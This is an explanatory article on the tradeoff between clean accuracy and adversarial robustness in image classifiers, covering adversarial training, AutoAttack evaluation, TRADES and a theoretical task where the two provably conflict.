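# The tradeoff between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness

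## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "cat" or "truck". Classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than classifiers trained only for accuracy. Researchers call this the tradeoff between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. Since at least 2018, they have debated whether it is inherent to the problem or results only from current data, models and methods.

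Most image classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples. The loss on an example is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A network can do well on these examples by memorising them, so engineers test the finished network on labelled examples they kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is its test accuracy. Robustness researchers usually call this clean accuracy (or standard or natural accuracy) because nobody has tampered with the images.

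Clean accuracy estimates the probability that the network correctly labels a new input from the same source as the test set. It does not measure accuracy on inputs from other sources or on inputs chosen because the network fails on them. Inputs that cause failures can be so rare among random draws that a test set of 10,000 images contains none, even when every image in the set has one very close to it.

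Most of the evidence on the tradeoff comes from three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale scans of handwritten digits, which are very easy to classify by current standards. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 50,000 of them for training. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as frog, ship or truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

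### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and used an optimiser to find a very small change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. This worked for every network and every image they tried. In one set of altered photographs, which look the same as the originals to a person, the ImageNet network AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich. They named these altered inputs adversarial examples.

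Their MNIST measurements show that a network with low test error can still fail on slightly altered images. One small network had a test error of 1.64%, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, where the full brightness range is 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused only 5%. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different images, so the quirks of a single training run cannot fully explain the errors.

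A change chosen by an attacker can do much more harm than a larger random one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows why for the simplest case, a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every value by up to ε moves each one in the direction of its weight's sign. The effects then add up, and the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the signs of the changes are random, the effects mostly cancel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). If all the weights are of equal size, the attacker's change moves the score about 55 times as far (roughly the square root of 3,072) as a typical random change of ε per value. Deep networks are often close enough to linear over short distances for the same attack to work.

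In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) concluded from the 2013 results that even classifiers with excellent test performance are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

### Risks, norms and budgets

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares two averages that make the subject precise. Let x be an input, y its correct label, L the loss, and E the average over random draws of (x, y) from the task.

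Clean risk = E[ L(x, y) ]

Robust risk = E[ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation δ is the change that the attacker adds to the input. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a new δ for each image. The attacker usually also knows every weight of the network. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the two risks are error rates, and subtracting each from 1 gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy. For training, engineers replace this error count with a smooth loss because the count has no useful gradient. The smooth loss is normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

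An attacker may always leave the image unchanged, so robust risk can never be lower than clean risk, as Zhao notes. A network's robust accuracy therefore never exceeds its clean accuracy. This follows from the definitions and is separate from the tradeoff, which concerns how clean accuracy changes when one network replaces another.

A perturbation δ is nearly always counted as allowed if its size in some norm is at most a limit ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 the attacker can change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end anywhere from 112 to 128. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes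 combined. With a limit of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image (values rescaled to run from 0 to 1), the attacker can shift all 3,072 values by about 2 steps each, or shift one colour value of one pixel by 127 steps and leave the rest unchanged.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, sets the perturbation budgets that most papers use: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. These budgets come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed region. If the true label does change within that region, the definition of robust accuracy penalises a classifier for correctly changing its prediction.

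### One round of adversarial training

Standard training lowers clean risk on the training set. Adversarial training lowers robust risk instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation: find the weights for which the worst allowed perturbation does the least damage. For the inner part they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. With typical CIFAR-10 settings (budget 8/255, step size 2/255, ten steps) one round goes like this:

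1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and add to each image a random perturbation δ from within the budget.
2. Run the perturbed images through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry. Where it is positive, raise the value by 2/255, and where it is negative, lower it by 2/255.
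4. Project: wherever the total change now exceeds 8/255 in either direction, cut it back to 8/255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken its ten steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed images, this time with respect to the weights, and change the weights so as to lower the loss. Then take the next batch.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

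where α is the step size. Suppose a red value starts 3 steps above its original and the gradient stays positive. It goes to 5, then 7, then 9, and the projection returns it to 8. Keeping the sign and discarding the magnitude is the linear classifier's worst case again: under an ℓ∞ budget every value may move equally far, so the attacker gains by moving all of them.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The attack ended on many different peaks, but the loss was nearly the same at each. This is decent evidence that gradient-following attacks rarely miss a much higher peak, though it cannot rule out an isolated one that no gradient leads to.

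The strength of the inner attack greatly affects robust accuracy. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network against a single full-size step from the unperturbed image. The network reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under a strong PGD attack. Starting the single step from a random point was enough to raise accuracy under that attack to 44.01%.

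Step 5 makes adversarial training slow. An ordinary weight update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each attack step adds another of both, so K attack steps multiply the computation by roughly K + 1, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Ten steps would therefore take eleven times as much computation as standard training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure at nine, because a backward pass that computes only the gradient for the image takes about half the work of a normal one. Measured times roughly match the K + 1 rule. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, training with seven attack steps took 5,418 minutes, against 780 for standard training. Their own method and the single-step method of Wong and colleagues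 were both designed to avoid this extra computation.

In the same comparison, the standard network labelled 95.01% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% under a 20-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained network labelled 87.25% of clean images correctly and 45.84% under attack.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper estimate

A robust accuracy figure such as 45.84% depends on the attack used to measure it. An attack that finds a perturbation that changes the label proves that the network is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have been too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Nobody has a practical way to compute the exact value for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem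 is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label a network gives a particular image. The share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. For most networks the lower bound is far too low to be useful, especially for those trained without regard to certification. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For one MNIST network trained with certification in mind, the certified lower bound is 93.32% and the strongest attack in a large comparison reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the bounds are 0.64 points apart.

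Researchers kept publishing defences that others soon broke, often because the original tests had used a badly tuned attack. To address this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

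The variety matters because a single attack can fail badly. Some networks produce such extreme output scores that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so attacks that follow this gradient cannot make progress. One such CIFAR-10 network had 81.30% clean accuracy. The PGD version that uses cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.67%, which makes the network look almost perfectly robust. The other PGD version, whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, reduced it to 41.16%.

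Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published, non-randomised models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than ten points for 13 models. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another's fell from 31.4% to zero. For the one remaining model, the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used an attack that needed far more computation. RobustBench then adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and *VanillaBench*, a comparison by Bunzel (2026), drew on AutoAttack scores for 186 models.

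RobustBench accepts only models on which these attacks work. It excludes networks that make random choices or have zero gradients, and it lowers a model's listed robust accuracy whenever someone finds a stronger attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors spot nearly all the altered images. This is a reasonable complaint about how well the test represents real attackers, but it doesn't make AutoAttack a less reliable measure of robust accuracy at a stated budget.

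### The question

Adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy, though it was once natural to expect no conflict. The allowed perturbations are meant to be changes that a person would ignore, so training a network to ignore them seems to teach it something true about the task. In the first experiment, Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network and got its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained without them. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the network's inner layers. Tsipras and colleagues later found similar gains when training data were scarce, but these became losses as the amount of data grew.

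Any claim that a loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable has to be judged against the best clean accuracy possible, which is that of the Bayes classifier. This classifier gives every input its most probable label. If 70% of the scans with an identical pattern of pixels are fours and 30% are nines, it labels the pattern a four and is wrong 30% of the time, and no other classifier can do better on that pattern. Nobody knows what the Bayes classifier is for photographs. It may or may not be robust, because its label for each input is defined without regard to nearby inputs.

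The question is whether, for a given task and budget, a classifier on the accuracy-robustness frontier with higher robust accuracy must have lower clean accuracy. The frontier is the highest robust accuracy reachable at each level of clean accuracy. Off the frontier, the tradeoff need not hold, since a classifier that guesses at random is poor on both measures. If a single classifier attains the best possible value of both, there is no conflict. If none does, past some point any further gain in robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy. The frontier over all possible classifiers depends only on the task and the budget. The frontier that engineers can reach also depends on their data, models and training methods, so a tradeoff there does not prove that one exists over all possible classifiers.

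## How much clean accuracy robust training costs

The most direct way to measure the drop in clean accuracy is to train the same network design twice on the same images, once with standard training and once with adversarial training, and compare the results. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 on CIFAR-10 for two network designs, one with layers ten times as wide as the other's. With adversarial training, the wide network's clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the narrow one's from 92.7% to 79.4%. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 3.5% to 45.8% for the wide network and from 0.8% to 43.7% for the narrow one.

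The wide network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 42 points of robust accuracy. Its errors on ordinary images rose from 4.8 per hundred to 12.7, or 2.6 times as many. More recent results are similar. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports clean accuracy of 94.1% with standard training and 87.8% with adversarial training.

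The loss varies a lot between datasets. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost only 0.4 points (99.2% to 98.8%), even though the attacker could change every pixel by 0.3 of the brightness range. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019), Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues found that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.84% to 71.52% for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and from 58.28% to 50.59% for the older AlexNet. They trained against a single-step attack with a budget of 0.005, about a third of the usual 4/255, so the loss at the usual budget is probably larger.

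### Larger budgets and larger training sets

Tsipras and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the CIFAR-10 network fixed. The network reached 92.20% clean accuracy with standard training. The table gives its accuracy after adversarial training, with robust accuracy measured at the budget used in training. In the "half clean" columns, half of each training batch was unaltered images.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean, all perturbed | Clean, half clean | Robust, all perturbed | Robust, half clean |
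|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

Training with fully perturbed batches lowers clean accuracy by 2.6, 5.7 and 12.6 points, so each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubles the loss in accuracy. The same pattern holds for ℓ2 budgets. On MNIST, the smallest ℓ∞ budget, 0.1, raised accuracy from 99.31% to 99.36%, but that is a difference of five test images.

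Ordinary adversarial training uses only perturbed images, which might explain why the network does worse on clean ones. The half-clean batches test this explanation. At 8/255, adding clean images raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Clean accuracy was still 7.5 points below the standard network's, so the lack of clean training images can't be the whole explanation.

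Tsipras and colleagues also varied the number of training images, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. When they trained on small subsets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST and slightly on the other two. The gain shrank as they added images, and on the full datasets the standard networks had higher clean accuracy.

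They attribute the early gain to adversarial training working as data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of training images under the same label. With few examples, many classifiers fit the training set equally well, and most of them are poor. Requiring the label to stay the same under small pixel changes rules out some of the poor ones. With many examples, the data already rule out the poor classifiers, and the requirement can start to exclude ones that are good on clean images. This explanation fits the curves, but even the full CIFAR-10 training set is small, so the experiment can't show whether the loss would persist with millions of images.

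### Comparing networks that nobody trained to be robust

Some early evidence for a tradeoff came from ordinary networks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, collected 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers, ranging in accuracy from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet, a design for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet, which an automated search had designed. For each one they looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label. A network that needs a larger perturbation is more robust by this measure. They then fitted a line through the six networks on the frontier, meaning those that no other network in the set beat on both accuracy and robustness:

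smallest ℓ∞ perturbation ≈ 0.029 · ln(clean error) + 0.062

AlexNet's clean error of 43.1% gives a perturbation of about 0.038, and NASNet's 17.3% gives 0.011. Halving the error lowers the perturbation by 0.02.

Su and colleagues found that the trend remained when they used only the 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly. This rules out the explanation that more accurate networks are easier to attack because they correctly label more of the difficult images, which might themselves be easier to attack. They suggest that when a network has learned to tell apart similar classes, such as breeds of dog, a small change to an image is enough to switch its label from one class to another.

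This is still weak evidence about robust training. The direction of the fitted line was guaranteed, because no network on a frontier beats another on both accuracy and robustness. The more accurate of any two must therefore be less robust. Only the line's steepness and logarithmic shape are findings. Networks off the frontier don't follow the line. One MobileNet had only 59.1% accuracy and was among the easiest to attack. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and mostly more accurate too. Su and colleagues conclude that a network's design affects its robustness more than its size does, and the designs in the set differ in many ways besides accuracy.

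The larger problem is that nobody had trained any of the 18 networks for robustness, so they show only how accurate and robust networks are after ordinary training. Measurements by Itazuri and colleagues show that the differences among such networks are small compared with the effect of adversarial training. At a budget of 0.005, the standard AlexNet withstood 2.48% of attacks and the standard ResNet-50 withstood 0.78%, which agrees with the ordering found by Su and colleagues. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood 81.25%. (These are shares of attacks that failed, which is not the same as robust accuracy.) The adversarially trained network also had 71.52% clean accuracy, so it beat the standard AlexNet by a wide margin on both measures.

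### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the main way to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy is to change the budget, which also changes the attack that the network is meant to withstand. A method called TRADES adds a separate control. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

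robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, is the sum of clean error and boundary error. Clean error is the probability that the network mislabels the clean image. Boundary error is the probability that it labels the clean image correctly but some allowed perturbation changes the label. The name comes from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the network's label changes. An image counts towards boundary error if it is on the correct side of this surface but close enough for an allowed perturbation to move it across.

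Standard training gave Mądry and colleagues' wide network a robust error of 96.5%, made up of 4.8% clean error and 91.7% boundary error. Adversarial training lowered the robust error to 54.2%, with 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error. It reduced boundary error by about 50 points and increased clean error by about 8 points.

TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training loss:

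minimise E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over allowed δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The first term is the loss of standard training. The second term penalises the network if any allowed perturbation changes its output much, and it doesn't involve the correct label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. At β = 0, only standard training is left. If β is extremely large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every image the same output, which reduces boundary error to zero and accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%.

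The second term is a smooth stand-in for boundary error. Zhang and colleagues justify the substitution for tasks with two classes, where f(x) is a single score and its sign gives the label. The product f(x) · f(x + δ) is negative when the perturbation δ flips the label. They pass this product through a loss function that is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or negative. The average loss can't be smaller than the share of images that an attacker can flip, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on boundary error. A similar argument bounds clean error. They prove that the combined bound is the tightest that holds for every possible data distribution. For more than two classes, they use the same method as a heuristic.

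A training round differs from ordinary adversarial training in three ways. The attack perturbs the image to move the network's output away from its output on the clean image, rather than to raise the loss on the correct label. It starts from a very small random change, because at the clean image the difference between the outputs is zero and so is its gradient. The weight update then lowers both terms of the loss together.

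Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 at a series of weights. The attack was 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

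As the weight β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, or about 0.16 clean points for each robust point. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

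### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

The rows of that table share a design, a dataset and a training method, so choosing a different row means moving along the accuracy-robustness frontier for that combination. A new method moves the frontier only if it improves one measure without lowering the other. Papers often report just the gain in robust accuracy, which could come from moving the frontier or from moving along it.

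On a larger network, Zhang and colleagues reported 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy for TRADES with β = 1. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored lower on both measures, with 87.30% and 47.04% under the same attack. With β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% and 56.61%, a much larger gain in robustness that came partly from giving up clean accuracy. The 1.3-point lead in clean accuracy at β = 1 is also not very reliable. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the earlier method themselves, they got 85.49% clean accuracy, almost two points below the published network, so implementation details can matter as much as the method.

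A later comparison with a stronger test found a smaller advantage for TRADES. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained several methods in one code base, averaged three runs of each and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, ordinary adversarial training reached 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy, while TRADES reached 85.35% and 51.88%. TRADES was thus 2.1 points lower in clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher in robust accuracy, which looks like movement along the tradeoff frontier.

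Wang and colleagues also proposed a method that does seem to improve the tradeoff. They identified training images that the network labels correctly but that an attacker can make it misclassify with a tenth of the perturbation budget. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training barely changed robust accuracy, and with a suitable setting it raised clean accuracy. Their method combines this with an extra loss term that encourages the output to change smoothly between perturbed versions of an image. On the wide network, it reached 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% robust accuracy, which are 0.05 and 0.80 points above ordinary adversarial training. On ResNet-18, the gains were 0.8 and 1.2 points. These gains are small compared with the clean accuracy lost to robust training, since standard training of a similar wide network gives about 95%.

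Most other methods cluster just as tightly. Wang and colleagues list AutoAttack results for eleven earlier methods on another small CIFAR-10 network. Eight of them have clean accuracy between 81.1% and 84.1% and robust accuracy between 48.2% and 50.8%. The other three have robust accuracy of only 37% to 40%. Two of these, GAIRAT and MAIL, also have lower clean accuracy than any of the eight, so they are worse on both measures than ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights.

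### False gains from weak attacks

The choice of attack can change which method seems best. One example is MART, a successor to TRADES. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the second TRADES term pulls the clean and perturbed outputs together even when the clean output is wrong. MART handles correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Wang and colleagues, this appears to help until the attack gets stronger:

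| Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |

MART lowers clean accuracy by 5 points. It raises robust accuracy by almost 2 points under a ten-step PGD attack but doesn't raise it under AutoAttack.

Testing against a weak attack can hide the tradeoff completely. Mądry and colleagues trained their wide network against a single-step attack and got 90.3% clean accuracy, three percentage points more than with PGD training. The network scored 95.1% against that same attack, but true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so this figure could not be a valid measure of robustness. The attack produced such a narrow range of perturbations that the network had learned to handle those specifically, and its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%.

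Other defences kept clean accuracy high but provided almost no robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested two earlier methods that add a penalty to the training loss. Models trained with these methods had clean accuracies of 94.64% and 95.34%, about as high as with standard training, but their accuracies under 20-step PGD were 0.15% and 0%.

A weak attack can even reverse the robustness ranking of two settings of one method. Zhang and colleagues attacked their larger TRADES networks with several algorithms, including one based on the optimiser L-BFGS that rarely succeeded. Under that attack, the β = 1 network kept 84.41% accuracy and the β = 6 network kept 81.58%. The β = 1 network also has higher clean accuracy, so it looks better on both measures. Under 20-step PGD, however, the β = 6 network is more robust, with 56.61% accuracy compared with 49.14% for β = 1. When an attack fails on nearly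 every image, accuracy under attack is close to clean accuracy, so the two appear to rise together.

### Uneven losses across classes

An average loss hides large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 class by class. These are the two classes with the highest error under standard training and the two with the lowest:

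| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, adversarial | Increase (points) | Robust error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |

Robust training lowers clean accuracy by more than five times as many points on cats as on cars, and the trained model is also far less robust on cats. Every class has the same number of images, so a shortage of cat images doesn't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with a different network, on a dataset of house numbers and with ℓ2 training.

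It is less clear that adversarial training harms difficult classes disproportionately. Errors on cats rose by a factor of 3.1 and errors on cars by a factor of 3.4. A method that roughly tripled every class's errors would produce a similar table. Xu and colleagues themselves ask whether the wider gap just follows from lower average accuracy, and they answer with a small mathematical model in which average accuracy hardly changes.

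The model has two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. One cloud is more spread out, so its class is harder to classify. For linear classifiers, an ℓ∞ attacker in effect moves the centre of each cloud towards the other by ε in every coordinate. The best robust boundary is therefore the best ordinary boundary for two clouds that are closer together. As the clouds approach each other, the compact one dominates more of the region between them, so the best boundary shifts towards the spread-out one. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the centres are at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the variances are 2 and 1, and ε is 0.5. Calculating the best linear boundaries for these values gives clean errors of 1.1% for the spread-out class and 0.8% for the compact class. Robust training raises the first to 1.5% and lowers the second to 0.5%, so the average rises only from 0.94% to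 0.99%.

This proves that robust training can shift errors from one class to another without a general fall in accuracy. It doesn't show that such shifts are the main cause of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, where even the two easiest classes lost accuracy.

Later work also finds that the gap between classes is common and hard to remove. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports differences between classes across many datasets, network designs and training schedules. These differences exist under standard training too, and adversarial training seems to enlarge them. They arise partly because some classes share features, which leads networks to confuse them. In that study, giving the weaker classes more weight in the loss to close the gap lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) lists more than half a dozen later methods that aim to even out robustness between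 classes, for example by adjusting the strength of the training attack for each class.

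## A task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict

Measurements on trained networks can't show whether a better method would avoid the loss of clean accuracy. A proof could, but only for a task whose probabilities are fully specified. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a task in 2018. Each input is a list of numbers instead of an image and belongs to one of two classes. Every classifier with very high clean accuracy on this task has low robust accuracy. Zhao still uses the task in 2026 to illustrate the tradeoff.

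### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently of each other

N(m, v) is the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and variance v. The numbers below use d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95.

A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. Its mean is 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and its standard deviation is 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features leaves the means at ±0.03 but divides the standard deviation by 100, to 0.01. Each mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

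An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature when the label is +1, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have exactly the same distribution as the other class's clean data. Under this attack, the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time, even though each change is small compared with the feature's natural standard deviation of 1. The attacker can't flip the sign of x₁, because that takes a change of at least 1, so a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

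The Bayes classifier uses every feature, adding up the evidence for each label as log odds. The strong feature, x₁, contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, toward one label or the other. The weak features together contribute 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so they nearly always outweigh x₁.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
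| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Sign of x₁ | 95% | 95% |

These results depend on the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.01, the attacker can only reduce the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to 0.02. The averaging classifier then has 97.7% robust accuracy and beats x₁ on both measures.

### The theorem and its proof

A classifier that mixes the two kinds of feature in some clever way might seem able to get 99% clean accuracy and keep most of its robustness. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η or more is at most

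pδ / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Each additional point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the bound by 19 points.

The proof considers the attacker described above, who shifts every weak feature by 2η against the true label y. This gives the weak features the distribution they would have on clean data with label −y. The "weak label" is the label that matches the weak features' distribution, so it is y on clean data and −y under attack.

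Divide the inputs into those where x₁ agrees with the weak label and those where it disagrees. Let A be the probability that the classifier's answer differs from the weak label when x₁ agrees with it, and let B be the same probability when x₁ disagrees. On clean data, x₁ agrees with probability p, and any answer that differs from the weak label is an error:

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

Under attack, the weak label is wrong, so an answer that differs from it is correct. The strong feature still equals y with probability p, but it now disagrees with the weak label in those cases:

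accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)A + pB

A and B are the same in both lines because the classifier uses only the features, and the attack doesn't change their distribution within each group. It changes only how common the two groups are.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB. Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least the accuracy under attack. The clean error is at most δ, so the accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p). The same bound applies to robust accuracy, which can only be lower because the attacker may have a stronger attack.

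The conflict comes from inputs where x₁ disagrees with the weak features, which make up 5% of clean data and 95% of attacked data. A classifier that follows x₁ on these inputs gets all of them wrong in the clean data, and one that follows the weak features gets all of them wrong in the attacked data.

The classifier that uses only x₁ reaches the bound, with 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. No classifier has higher robust accuracy. The theorem limits robust accuracy to 95% for any classifier with clean accuracy of 95% or more, and a classifier with lower clean accuracy has robust accuracy below 95% because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

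The proof uses only the probabilities A and B. It assumes nothing about the classifier's form or training, so it covers deep networks as well as simple rules. The bound also holds with unlimited data, since it applies even to the Bayes classifier, which is defined from the true distribution.

This result also applies to nonlinear classifiers. The paper's other theorem describes what training produces for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a margin between the classes, when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss over the whole distribution gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the robust loss gives a classifier that ignores the weak features and has accuracy p on both measures. Roughly speaking, a feature helps a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack only if its average product with the label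 is larger than the attack budget ε. That average is 0.9 for x₁ and 0.03 for a weak feature, so a budget of 0.06 rules out the weak ones.

### The data's geometry and the attacker's norm

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studies a model in which brittleness comes from the shape of the data, whereas the Tsipras task specifies in advance which features are brittle. The two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, picking the values that make the data most probable. It then labels an input x with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

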